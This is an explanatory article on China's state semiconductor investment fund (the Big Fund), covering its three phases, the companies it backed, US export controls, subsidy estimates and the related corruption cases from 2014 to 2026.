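# China's Big Fund: state investment in semiconductors and self-sufficiency in AI computing power

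## How the Big Fund was set up and what Phase I bought, 2014 to 2018

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, is the Chinese central government's main vehicle for buying stakes in the country's chip companies. It consists of three separately incorporated companies, Phase I (2014), Phase II (2019) and Phase III (2024), all managed by Sino IC Capital. Their purpose is to make China less dependent on foreign chips. In 2014 the concern was mostly phones, computers and a very large import bill. It now includes compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Some of the companies that China relies on for compute first received Big Fund money under Phase I.

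### From design to packaged chip

Engineers design a chip's circuit with specialised software and send the files to a factory, or fab. Many design companies, including Nvidia, own no fabs and use a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the world's largest foundry. SMIC and Hua Hong are the two largest in mainland China.

Fabrication starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 200 or 300 millimetres (8 or 12 inches) across. Machines deposit a film, project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, etch the pattern into the film, and repeat these steps until the circuit is complete. The industry labels each generation of technology with a process node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Chips at 28 nm and above are called mature-node chips and are used in cars, appliances and power supplies,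 while AI processors need much smaller nodes.

Memory chips are a separate business. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. After fabrication, packaging firms cut up the wafer, enclose and wire the chips, and test them. Advanced packaging joins several chips, such as a processor and its HBM, into one tightly connected unit. All these stages depend on suppliers of equipment and materials, and in 2014 American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominated the most demanding parts of that market.

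### Earlier programmes and the gap in 2014

China had tried to build a semiconductor industry before the Big Fund. Project 908, which began in 1990, was meant to give the Huajing factory in Wuxi a modern production line. Approvals, financing and construction took so long that the line opened around 1998 with technology several generations old. Project 909 moved faster: the state set up the Hua Hong group in Shanghai in April 1996, and by July 1997 the group had a joint venture with the Japanese company NEC. But NEC supplied the technology and the product, DRAM, and the venture lost heavily when memory prices collapsed in 2001. It then turned to foundry work, and today's Hua Hong grew out of the venture.

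From 2008 the government tried research funding instead. The 01 programme supported processors, other core components and basic software, and the 02 programme supported chipmaking equipment and processes. Several equipment makers owe their early products to the 02 money. But research grants could not pay for fabs that cost several billion dollars each, and Chinese foundries had trouble raising that much elsewhere.

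By 2014 SMIC was about two years behind TSMC at 28 nm, according to the Chinese chip-news site Laoyaoba's *中芯国际追赶行业领先技术*. The national trade association counted 38.3% of chips as domestic in 2013, but that figure included the output of foreign companies such as Intel, and Laoyaoba put real self-sufficiency at 20%. China Daily (2014) reported that China spent $232.2 billion on imported chips in 2013, more than the $219.6 billion it spent on foreign oil. This comparison became a standard argument for intervention, though it overstates China's own consumption because many of those chips were re-exported in phones and laptops.

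### The 2014 guidelines and Made in China 2025

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its guidelines for the semiconductor industry in June 2014. For 2015, it wanted sales above 350 billion yuan and volume production at 32/28 nm. For 2020, it wanted annual sales growth above 20%, "large-scale mass production" at 16/14 nm (as translated in The Wire China's *Big Fund*, 2025), and Chinese equipment and materials good enough for foreign buyers. By 2030, the main parts of the supply chain were to reach an advanced international level. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, calculated that the growth target implied 2020 revenue of $143 billion, about 3.5 times the 2013 figure.

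SEMI thought the real change was in the method of support, much of which would now come from investment funds run on market lines. Existing tax breaks for designers and foundries stayed and were extended to testing firms. Digitimes noted that the central government also planned a national fund of 120 billion yuan, mainly for construction.

The guidelines list goals for revenue, process nodes and packaging, but no percentage for self-sufficiency. Some accounts attribute one to them, including the law firm King & Spalding's *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016), which says China was to meet half its chip consumption from domestic production by 2020. Self-sufficiency targets came with Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial plan, which aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and key materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Commentators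 often quote these as chip targets, although they cover many industries. The plan's technical roadmap gave separate figures for chips, with domestic output equal to 49% of domestic demand by 2020 and 75% by 2030.

### Shareholders, board and manager

Phase I was founded on 26 September 2014 as a joint-stock company. The Ministry of Finance holds just over 36% of it, China Development Bank (a state bank that lends for policy purposes) about 22%, and China Tobacco, the state cigarette monopoly, about 11%. China Mobile and the state defence-electronics group CETC hold smaller stakes, and a few private companies also joined. Each shareholder pledges a sum (registered capital) and pays it in stages (paid-in capital).

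The board sets strategy and approves the large projects. Sino IC Capital, which China Development Bank helped found in August 2014 with a 45% stake, finds the companies, negotiates the terms and manages the holdings. The Big Fund nearly always takes a minority stake, so the company's existing managers stay in charge. It has also put money into sub-funds run by other managers, which invest in smaller firms than it would consider directly.

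A stake has advantages over a grant. The state shares in the gain if the company prospers, usually has a seat on the board, and can sell the stake. Phase I planned to invest for five years and recover its money over the next five, with another five in reserve. The state may still pay more for a stake than a private investor would, and the OECD later counted state equity on such favourable terms as a subsidy.

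The Big Fund can sell its stakes most easily when the shares trade on a stock exchange, but much of its money went into individual plants whose shares do not. According to Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026), SMIC is to issue new shares of its own to the fund and four other investors in return for their combined 49% of one such plant, its Beijing subsidiary SMIC North. A Shanghai Stock Exchange committee approved the deal, worth about 40.6 billion yuan, in May 2026. The fund will receive shares that it can eventually sell in the market.

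### Local money and Hua Hong's fabs in Wuxi

The Big Fund is a guidance fund, the Chinese term for a government investment fund that buys stakes to serve industrial policy and attract other investors. Provinces and cities have their own. By early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds, which had raised 4.76 trillion yuan of a combined target of 11 trillion. Shanghai's was among the largest chip funds. Its first two phases, from 2016 and 2020, each had registered capital of 24 billion yuan, according to Dataquest's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*. Some plans were far bigger than what came of them. In February 2018 the city of Chongqing, Sino IC Capital and the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup agreed to set up a firm with 100 billion yuan of registered capital, according to Xinhua's *China to set up 16-bln-USD integrated circuit investment firm* (2018), but Unigroup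 was insolvent within three years.

Hua Hong's three 12-inch fabs in Wuxi, a city west of Shanghai, show how central and local money fit together, because the company has published each investor's contribution. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *股東特別大會通告* (2018), a notice to shareholders, and its *Annual Report 2017* (2018) give the figures for 2018. Its *Major Transactions in Relation to the JV Agreement, the JV Investment Agreement* (2023) gives those for the second fab. *为了“把握半导体行业发展机遇” ！56亿元募资改道无锡三期，华虹宏力加码12英寸特色工艺*, by the journalist 黄 (2026), sets out the terms that Hua Hong announced for the third in September 2026.

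| | First fab, 2018 | Second fab, 2023 | Third fab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong and its Shanghai subsidiary | $918m (51%) | $2,050m (51%) | $2,127m (51%) |
| Big Fund | $522m (29%), Phase I | $1,166m (29%), Phase II | $626m (15%), Phase III |
| China Development Bank vehicle | none | none | $584m (14%) |
| Wuxi investment company | $360m (20%) | $804m (20%) | $834m (20%) |
| Total equity | $1.8bn | $4.02bn | $4.17bn |
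| Whole project, including debt | $2.5bn | $6.7bn | $6.95bn |

The ownership split barely changed in eight years. Hua Hong kept 51%, the city held a fifth, and central government investors held 29%. When the first fab needed another $800 million in 2022, Hua Hong Semiconductor told its shareholders that Phase II would invest and Phase I would not contribute. Phase I's share fell to 20.58% and Phase II took 8.42%, which kept their combined share at 29%. In 2026 the same 29% share went partly to a Phase III vehicle and partly to China Development Bank.

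For each dollar the Big Fund invested, total investment was about $4.80 in the first fab, $5.70 in the second and $11 in the third. The third figure falls to $5.70 if China Development Bank money is added to the fund's. The first figure also needs adjusting, because on the day Phase I agreed to join that fab, it also agreed to buy 242.4 million new shares in Hua Hong itself at HK$12.90 each. The shares came to HK$3.13 billion, or roughly $400 million, which is also what the parent company put directly into the fab. If both payments are counted, Phase I committed more than $900 million in connection with a $2.5 billion project, and the multiple falls below three.

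Most of the other money was also public. State companies in Shanghai control Hua Hong. The Wuxi investor in the first fab belonged to city and district enterprises, and Wuxi set up investment vehicles of 5.8 billion yuan for the second fab and 6 billion for the third, according to ChinaTechNews' *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026). Private savings came in mainly through the stock market. Hua Hong raised about 20.9 billion yuan net in its 2023 Shanghai listing, in which Phase II also invested. It spent some 12.4 billion of that on the second fab and is moving another 5.56 billion to the third. So the other investors the Big Fund drew in were mainly parts of the Chinese state, which would have had trouble coordinating a project of this size without it.

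Under the agreement for the second fab, Phase II's 29% stake lets it nominate two of the seven directors. Hua Hong nominates three, the city one and the employees one, and Hua Hong chooses the chairman and the general manager. But every director present must agree to any material change in the fab's capacity or line of business, and to a bond issue, a merger or a change in registered capital. The Big Fund therefore cannot run the fab, but its directors can block these changes. For the third fab, Zhitong Finance's *Huahong Hongli (01347) entered into a joint venture investment agreement* (2026) mentions a redemption right from Hua Hong's Shanghai subsidiary, which makes China Development Bank's stake look more like a loan.

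All three fabs are for specialty chips: power devices, analogue chips, and small processors with built-in memory. The first uses 90 to 65 nm processes and has a capacity of about 40,000 wafers a month, according to SEMI China. The second uses 65/55 to 40 nm processes. The third should start in December 2027 and reach about 55,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's *China’s 2nd-largest Foundry Hua Hong Unveils US$2B Wuxi Expansion* (2026) puts the resulting increase in Wuxi output at roughly 30%. (The $2 billion is approximately Hua Hong's own contribution.) Demand is plentiful, and Hua Hong's plants ran at 102.8% of nominal capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Although none of these fabs is for AI processors, Phase III put more than $600 million into the third fab's company. 每日经济新闻's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026) reported that its 15% stake was registered in October.

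### What Phase I bought

Phase I raised 138.7 billion yuan, or about $22 billion. Other published figures measure different things. Digitimes reported 120 billion yuan, the amount planned in mid-2014. The company's registered capital is 98.7 billion yuan, and the other 40 billion came from preference shares. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) rounds the total to 130 billion and counts 75 projects.

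About 67% of Phase I's money went to manufacturing, including memory fabs. Design received 17%, packaging and testing 10%, and equipment and materials 6%. That split made sense if the problem was a shortage of Chinese fabs and those fabs could keep buying their machines abroad. Before 2018, Phase I's managers had little reason to doubt that foreign machines would remain available.

SMIC was Phase I's central investment, and the fund put money into both the listed parent and individual plants. In 2015 it paid about HK$3.1 billion for some 11.5% of the parent. It then invested $636 million in SMIC North in 2016 and another $900 million in 2017. In January 2018 it agreed to put $946.5 million into SMIC South in Shanghai, alongside $800 million from Shanghai's own chip fund. The deal raised SMIC South's registered capital from $210 million to $3.5 billion. SMIC South is the Phase I investment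 most directly relevant to AI, because SMIC installed its most advanced production lines there. It began 14 nm production in late 2019, just within the State Council's deadline, although early volumes were far too small to count as large-scale.

Phase I helped found the memory chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in Wuhan in 2016. YMTC's holding company had registered capital of 38.6 billion yuan, with 51% from Tsinghua Unigroup and the rest from the Big Fund and investors in Hubei province. According to SEMI China, YMTC had a working 32-layer NAND chip by the end of 2017 and reached volume production in 2018. YMTC grew out of XMC, a Wuhan foundry that already ran a 12-inch fab and had begun developing this kind of memory. State investors later had to rescue YMTC from Unigroup's collapse. Phase I still owns 11.97% of YMTC, according to TrendForce.

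Hua Hong received the $522 million for Wuxi and the HK$3.13 billion for its own shares. Phase I also paid about 4.8 billion yuan in 2015 for 9% of Sanan Optoelectronics, which works with compound semiconductors, materials such as gallium arsenide and gallium nitride that outperform silicon in radio and power chips. The fund bought those shares from Sanan's parent company, so the cash did not go into Sanan's factories. SEMI China lists a separate 1.6 billion yuan for a Sanan project to make communications chips.

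All three big packaging companies took Phase I money. The simplest deal was Huatian's, in which the fund paid 500 million yuan for a 27% stake in the company's Xi'an subsidiary. The fund's stakes in JCET and Tongfu grew out of foreign acquisitions.

Suppliers got small sums by comparison. The fund's first investment, in December 2014, was 480 million yuan for AMEC, a Shanghai maker of etching machines that had developed with the help of 02-programme grants. This was about a third of one percent of Phase I's capital, a very small investment in the part of the industry where China depended most on foreigners. The fund also put roughly 700 million yuan into the holding company behind Zing Semiconductor, one of the few Chinese firms then making 12-inch silicon wafers. Zing could produce 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2018, and SEMI China gives its target for the end of 2020 as 300,000.

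### Buying abroad

Besides paying for capacity, the fund was used to help Chinese companies acquire foreign ones, according to Digitimes. These acquisitions began in packaging. In 2015 JCET bought STATS ChipPAC of Singapore, which had more revenue than JCET, for about $780 million. JCET could provide only $260 million of this itself. The Big Fund supplied $150 million in equity and a $140 million loan, a SMIC subsidiary added $100 million, and bank debt covered most of the rest. JCET gained plants in Singapore and South Korea and STATS ChipPAC's advanced packaging technology, and became the world's third-largest packager. The fund later exchanged its interest for JCET shares and by 2018 was JCET's largest shareholder.

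Tongfu's purchase followed the same pattern. In 2016 it paid the American chip designer AMD about $371 million for 85% of two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia. The Big Fund held nearly half of the two holding companies used for the deal, and later swapped those stakes for Tongfu shares worth 1.9 billion yuan. AMD kept 15% and remained the plants' main customer, so Tongfu also gained orders. SEMI China ranks Tongfu seventh in the world in 2017, with 3.3% of the market. Neither purchase would have been likely on that scale without state money. Together they gave China a strong position in packaging well before it had one in fabrication.

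Equipment makers were much harder to buy. In May 2016 Fujian Grand Chip, a Chinese investment fund, offered about €670 million for Aixtron, a German company whose machines grow the crystal layers in compound semiconductors. The German government cleared the bid but withdrew its clearance in October. In December President Obama prohibited the purchase of Aixtron's American business on national security grounds, and the bidder gave up. A leasing company backed by the Big Fund had agreed to provide part of the financing, and the US Treasury cited that link when it announced the decision.

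The fund was more directly involved in the bid for Xcerra, a Massachusetts maker of chip-testing equipment. Hubei Xinyan, an investment partnership backed by the Big Fund, became the buyer in a $580 million takeover agreed in 2017. The two sides dropped the deal in February 2018, when it was clear that the American committee that reviews foreign investment would not approve it. Cohu, an American competitor, bought Xcerra later that year.

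## US sanctions, Phase II, a bankruptcy and corruption cases, 2018 to 2023

### The ZTE order

In April 2018 the United States cut ZTE, a Shenzhen company that was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, off from American parts. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. The case arose from its shipments of American equipment to Iran and North Korea. In March 2017 ZTE had admitted 380 violations of US export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell listed goods, software or services abroad. It had also destroyed evidence of its Iranian business. It accepted penalties of $1.19 billion and a seven-year ban on receiving American exports, which US officials suspended on condition that it complied with the settlement.

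ZTE then lied to the US government, saying that it had punished, or soon would punish, 39 employees involved in the violations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE sent the letters of reprimand only after officials asked for proof in February 2018, and all but one of the employees had received a bonus for 2016. The bureau, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, activated the ban on 15 April. It was to last until March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018), and it covered software and technology as well as goods.

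American companies supplied only an estimated 25 to 30% of ZTE's components, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. But these included the Qualcomm processors in its phones, for which ZTE had no Chinese replacement ready. ZTE had told the Bureau of Industry and Security that a ban "would effectively destroy the Company". It survived because Xi Jinping appealed to President Trump. In July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow, the bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban.

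DigiChina's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* notes that many people in China thought ZTE had been reckless, but they also saw that one US government department could close a major Chinese company. Axios' *U.S. smackdown of ZTE proves Xi's point* (2018) recalled that week that Xi had compared dependence on foreign core technology to building a house on another person's foundation. The same article cites a Reuters report that senior officials had already met the Big Fund's managers to discuss speeding up their plans. Two people told reporters that the fund would now spend a larger share of its money on chip design, according to an article carried by Firstpost. Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, called for heavy investment in advanced chips in a speech that Dai reported for the South China Morning Post.

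More design companies would have solved only part of the problem, because design companies need foundries and foundries need machines. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a new DRAM maker, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's almost finished fab could not begin volume production. This was the more worrying case for the Big Fund, because Phase I had spent so little on equipment and materials. Huawei, China's largest telecoms company and chip designer, joined the Entity List in May 2019.

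### Phase II

The fund's managers had begun raising money for a second phase before the ZTE order. They were seeking 150 billion yuan in July 2018, according to Caixin's *The Wake-Up Call for China’s Chip Industry* (2018). Phase II was established in October 2019 with registered capital of 204 billion yuan, or about $29 billion. The Ministry of Finance supplied 11% of this, compared with 36% of Phase I, and local governments made up much of the difference. State investors from Shanghai, Chongqing, Chengdu, Wuhan and Zhejiang province pledged 15 billion yuan each.

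Sino IC Capital's managers said in 2019 that Phase II would focus more on equipment and materials. They wanted to build up existing makers of etching, film-deposition, testing and cleaning machines, and to fill gaps such as lithography, the step that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer. They also planned to press the fabs in the fund's portfolio to buy Chinese machines.

Phase II still put most of its money into fabs. By March 2022 it had committed about 79 billion yuan, and the brokerage CSC Financial calculated that manufacturing accounted for 75%, a larger share than in Phase I. Equipment and materials received about 10%. The managers could reasonably defend this split, since a fab costs far more than an equipment company and Chinese equipment makers need fabs willing to try their new machines. But the fabs still bought most of their critical machines from the United States, Japan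 and the Netherlands, so much of the money intended to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers went to them.

SMIC was again the main recipient. On 15 May 2020 the US government announced a rule to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. The same day, SMIC disclosed that Phase II would put $1.5 billion into SMIC South, its most advanced plant, with $750 million more from Shanghai's second chip fund. SMIC added its own money, and the plant's registered capital rose from $3.5 billion to $6.5 billion. SMIC's stake in the plant fell to 38.5%, slightly above the 37.6% that Phases I and II held together. In July Phase II bought about 3.5 billion yuan of shares in SMIC's Shanghai listing. In December it agreed to invest $1.22 billion in a joint venture with SMIC and the Beijing government for a fab to make chips at 28 nm and above. In eight months Phase II had committed about $3.2 billion to SMIC,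 around a tenth of the fund's capital.

That December the United States put SMIC on the Entity List. Officials would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only for chips at 10 nm and below, and would consider other applications case by case. SMIC could therefore still equip its new mature-node fab in Beijing, but SMIC South could no longer count on buying the equipment it needed to move to smaller nodes.

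In August 2020 the State Council exempted qualifying makers of chips at 28 nm or below from corporate income tax for ten years. It exempted those at 65 nm or below for five years and halved their rate for the next five. It also promised to help chip companies list on Chinese stock exchanges, including Shanghai's STAR Market for technology firms.

### How large the subsidy was

A government that buys shares at a fair price isn't giving a subsidy, so the size of a Big Fund investment is a poor measure of the subsidy in it. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tried to estimate such subsidies. Its study *Measuring distortions in international markets* puts total government support for 21 large chip companies at more than $50 billion from 2014 to 2018. The four Chinese companies in the study were SMIC, Hua Hong, JCET and Tsinghua Unigroup (Sauvage and Steidl, 2022, *China's semiconductor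 subsidies in comparative perspective*).

Grants and tax breaks are fairly easy to find in company accounts, but subsidies through equity are much harder to measure. If a government pays more than the market price for listed shares, the excess is a subsidy. Most fabs have no listed shares, so the subsidy could be anything from zero to the whole investment. The OECD therefore also looked at state shareholders' later returns, and counted any shortfall below what private investors would demand as support. If a state fund has $1 billion in a company that returns 3% a year, and private investors would demand 10%, the shortfall is $70 million a year. A fund that keeps its money in such a company continues to subsidise it, even if the fund paid a fair price at the start.

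OECD's *Government support in industrial sectors* (2023) used this method to estimate $5 billion to $15 billion for six companies with state shareholders. China provided 86% of all the below-market equity the OECD found, and 98% of the below-market debt. TechNode (2019) reported that total support for SMIC was more than 40% of its revenue, the highest proportion in the sample. Unigroup received the largest amount, including $3.14 billion in below-market borrowing, while SMIC and JCET had just under $700 million each. The four Chinese companies' assets doubled over the period, but their average profit margin in 2018 was a fifth of their foreign competitors'.

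The threefold range for equity comes from the choice of benchmark. In a later study of 13 industries, the OECD calculated the required return both from a standard model of investment risk and from the industry's average return, and the results differed widely. A new fab also usually loses money for years whoever owns it, so poor returns between 2014 and 2018 may reflect a subsidy, a long-term investment, or both. Finally, four companies are a small sample of China's industry, and the data stop before Phase II began.

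Later research has not settled the matter. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, praise the OECD's work but find that China's subsidies are comparable to other countries' after allowing for the size of its market. They base this partly on a database of policy announcements that leaves out the Chinese government's financial support, except for the Big Fund's launch in 2014. They also estimate subsidies indirectly, from production costs that other factors cannot explain. In its newer database, the OECD puts subsidies to chip companies based in China at nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022, against a global industry average of just over 2% since 2005. That database does not yet count cheap equity, the Big Fund's main form of support.

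The Chinese economists Zhu and Guo argue in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* that profits, internal cash and equity finance, rather than cheap credit, increasingly drive China's new industries. This argument is weak for chips because much of the equity came from the state. ChinaTalk found in a study of Chinese chip equipment makers that subsidies in 2021 amounted to only 27% of the investment these companies received.

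### Tsinghua Unigroup

Unigroup, which had by far the most below-market debt in the OECD's sample, defaulted within a year of the study's publication. Tsinghua University owned 51% of it, and its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, held the other 49% through an investment company. Under Zhao, Unigroup bought the phone-chip designers Spreadtrum and RDA, the networking company H3C and the French smart-card supplier Linxens. In 2015 it also explored a $23 billion bid for the American memory maker Micron, but no deal followed. Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) reports that Unigroup's assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019.

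Unigroup borrowed most of the money for this. By mid-2020 its liabilities had reached about 200 billion yuan, many of them due soon, while YMTC and its other chip projects would need cash for years. Lenders had assumed that the state would back a university company in a favoured industry. In November 2020 Unigroup failed to repay a 1.3 billion yuan bond, and in December it defaulted on dollar bonds as well. A creditor bank applied to restructure it, and a Beijing court accepted the case in July 2021. A consortium led by two Chinese investment firms, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, won with an offer of about 60 billion yuan and took control in July 2022. Zhao had publicly attacked the deal as a giveaway of state assets. According to Xiao's *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*, the restructured Unigroup has since been less ambitious.

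The Big Fund announced in 2015 that it would invest up to 10 billion yuan in Unigroup's chip business, but it held shares only in Unigroup's chip companies, never in the parent. Phase I held a large minority stake in YMTC, and both phases owned shares in Unisoc, the company formed from Spreadtrum and RDA. Phase II had invested about 2.25 billion yuan in Unisoc only months before Unigroup defaulted. YMTC and Unisoc continued to operate, so the fund kept its stakes, while Unigroup's creditors and its two shareholders took the direct losses. But YMTC had lost the parent that was supposed to finance it, and the Big Fund and Hubei province had to provide more of the money.

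### The 2022 investigations

In July 2022 the Communist Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection announced investigations of Lu Jun, a former president of Sino IC Capital, and Ding Wenwu, who was still the Big Fund's president. In August it named three more current or former Sino IC Capital managers: Du Yang, Liu Yang and Yang Zhengfan. The commission said it suspected serious violations of discipline and law, the party's usual wording in corruption cases, but did not identify any deals.

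Sino IC Capital's managers could have engaged in self-dealing because they negotiated the deals and knew well in advance which companies would receive state money, and at what valuation. A relative or friendly fund with that knowledge could have bought shares early and sold them after the Big Fund's investment raised the price. Sub-funds offered another opportunity, because outside managers earned fees on the fund's money and put it into private companies that few others could value. The Big Fund had no website and disclosed little about its decisions, so competitors and journalists had few ways to notice a conflict of interest.

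Zhao came under investigation in the same crackdown, and in May 2025 a court in Jilin province convicted him of corruption and embezzlement. According to Caixin, he had embezzled more than 470 million yuan in state assets between 2018 and 2021. The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence* reported that the court also found he had illegally earned profits for family and friends and harmed a listed company, and that it fined him 12 million yuan. He received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which becomes life imprisonment if he commits no further crime in that time. The findings concern his conduct at Unigroup and do not show that anyone at the Big Fund broke the law. By December 2026 his was the only widely reported verdict among these cases.

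The fund made almost no new investments for several months after the arrests. ChinaTalk found that government and private investment in chip-equipment companies also fell sharply in 2022 and recovered only slightly in 2023. China also had Covid lockdowns in 2022, so the investigations cannot explain the whole drop. The fund was investing again by early 2023, and in March Zhang Xin, an official from the industry ministry, became its head.

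### The October 2022 controls and YMTC

The fund's inactive months coincided with the broadest US restrictions so far. Earlier measures had mostly singled out companies, while the rules of 7 October 2022 applied to technologies anywhere in China. They required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and parts for its supercomputers. A licence also became necessary for American equipment going to any Chinese fab that made

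- processors with the three-dimensional transistors typical of 16/14 nm and below,
- DRAM at 18 nm or below, or
- NAND flash with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

Officials would normally refuse a licence when the fab had a Chinese owner. The rules also restricted exports of components that Chinese companies could use to build their own chipmaking machines, which affected the suppliers Phase II had meant to support. American citizens and residents could no longer help such fabs without a licence, which had an immediate effect because the equipment makers' engineers install, adjust and repair the machines.

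YMTC was one of the first companies affected. It had made 128-layer NAND since 2020 and was moving to 232 layers, close to the best that Samsung or Micron could offer. American engineers left its plant in Wuhan within days, and Apple dropped a plan to use its chips in iPhones. The Commerce Department had put YMTC on a list of companies whose use of American goods it could not verify. In December it moved YMTC to the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to all American technology, regardless of the chip. YMTC cut about a tenth of its staff and delayed its second fab.

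The Big Fund responded with equity investments. By early March 2023, company records showed that YMTC had nearly doubled its registered capital, from 56.3 billion to 105.3 billion yuan. Phase II pledged 12.9 billion of the new money for a stake of about 12%, and two state investors from Hubei pledged the rest. YMTC could now pay its staff, continue its research and order machines from Chinese suppliers such as AMEC and Naura, but it still could not buy the American etching and deposition tools it had planned to use. In October, Phase II put another 14.6 billion yuan into Changxin Xinqiao, an affiliate of the DRAM maker CXMT. The two deals together amounted to more than an eighth of Phase II's capital.

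In December 2022 Reuters reported that China was preparing a support package of more than one trillion yuan, about $143 billion, over five years. Most of it would subsidise purchases of Chinese equipment, with fabs recovering 20% of the cost, and it could start as early as the first quarter of 2023. In January 2023 Bloomberg reported that officials were holding back from large new chip subsidies because Covid had strained the government's finances, and were looking for cheaper measures, such as lower prices for materials. Beijing did not announce the package, but it widened tax relief for chip companies in 2023. Its next large injection of capital came in May 2024, through Phase III of the Big Fund.

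## Phase III's money and investments, 2024 to December 2026

### The ministry, the cities and the banks

Phase III was established on 24 May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two phases raised together. TechNode counted 19 shareholders. The Ministry of Finance is the largest with 17.44%, followed by China Development Bank's investment arm with 10.47% and Shanghai Guosheng, a holding company of the Shanghai government, with 8.72%. The ministry's percentage is less than half what it was in Phase I, but it pledged more money, about 60 billion yuan compared with 36 billion.

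The new shareholders are the big state-owned commercial banks. China Construction Bank, Bank of China, ICBC and Agricultural Bank of China each hold 6.25%, and Bank of Communications holds 5.81%. Together these five pledged about 106 billion yuan, nearly a third of the total. Postal Savings Bank has a smaller stake, and The Standard reported that all six banks had disclosed their contributions. Chinese law generally bars commercial banks from buying shares in industrial companies unless the state makes an exception. The exception for Phase III gave the government a large source of money outside its budget and exposed the banks to the risks of chipmaking.

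Phase III may not yet have all of its 344 billion yuan to spend. In June 2025, a year after its registration, it had reportedly secured only part of the total. China Construction Bank pledged 21.5 billion yuan and has ten years from the fund's registration to pay it, according to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024), so its last instalment could arrive as late as 2034. The fund is to support the industry for 15 years, according to Bork's *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*.

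Sino IC Capital has also lost some of its control. In a stock-exchange notice of December 2025, SMIC describes Phase III as a self-managed fund and names Sino IC Capital as manager of only Phases I and II, although Tom's Hardware's *China starts Big Fund III spending* says the firm manages Phase III too. The firm still runs one of Phase III's investment vehicles. After the corruption investigations of 2022, the government had reason not to let one manager choose every deal.

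### Three investment vehicles

Phase III invests mostly through limited partnerships, in which it supplies nearly all the money and a separate manager picks the companies. It set up the first two on 31 December 2024. Sino IC Capital manages Huaxin Dingxin, which has about 93 billion yuan of pledged capital. Guotou Jixin has 71 billion yuan, 99.9% of it from Phase III, according to the software company IndiaNIC, and its manager belongs to the state investment group SDIC. The National AI Industry Investment Fund followed in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. The three vehicles together account for about 224 billion yuan, or 65% of Phase III's registered capital, and Phase III can invest the rest directly. Adding their capital to Phase III's registered 344 billion yuan would count the same money twice.

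Huaxin Dingxin mainly invests in advanced packaging and reusable circuit designs, which chip designers license instead of creating their own. By August 2026 it had disclosed only two investments, according to TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade site ijiwei. Huaxin Dingxin paid 300 million yuan for 31.58% of Tiansui Xinyuan, whose main assets are designs for processing camera images in cars and driving displays. It also took 18% of Anhui Juhe Microelectronics, a packaging company in Hefei that makes the base layers on which several small chips, called chiplets, can work as one processor. This could help China, whose foundries struggle to make very large advanced chips, though Juhe's contribution will depend more on its customers and output than on its technical specialty.

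Guotou Jixin, which covers equipment and materials, has been much more active. Its best-known investment is 450 million yuan in Piotech Jianke, a subsidiary of the Chinese deposition-tool maker Piotech. Piotech Jianke develops machines for hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two chips directly, without solder. This allows the contacts to sit closer together, so a stack of memory chips can be thinner and faster. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* reports that the funding round began in September 2025 at a valuation of 2.5 billion yuan. Phase III also invested in Nantong Crystal, a materials supplier, that autumn.

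In July 2026 Guotou Jixin joined the owners of Compart, a Singapore company that makes parts that control gas flow in chipmaking machines. Compart has more than 70% of the world market for one such part, a type of flow block, and sells to the leading foreign toolmakers. According to 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026), Fortune Precision, a parts maker in Shenyang, put 600 million yuan into a new company to buy into Compart, other investors added 1.57 billion, and a bank lent 1 billion. In May 2025 the new company's subsidiary bought 64.42% of a Zhejiang holding company that owned almost all of Compart.

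Guotou Jixin invested more than a year after control of Compart had changed hands, so its money helped finance an acquisition that Fortune Precision had already completed. Buying shares in a Chinese company was a less conspicuous way to own a foreign supplier than the failed bids for Aixtron and Xcerra. But owning Compart does not give China a complete machine, and much of Compart's value depends on foreign toolmakers continuing to buy from it.

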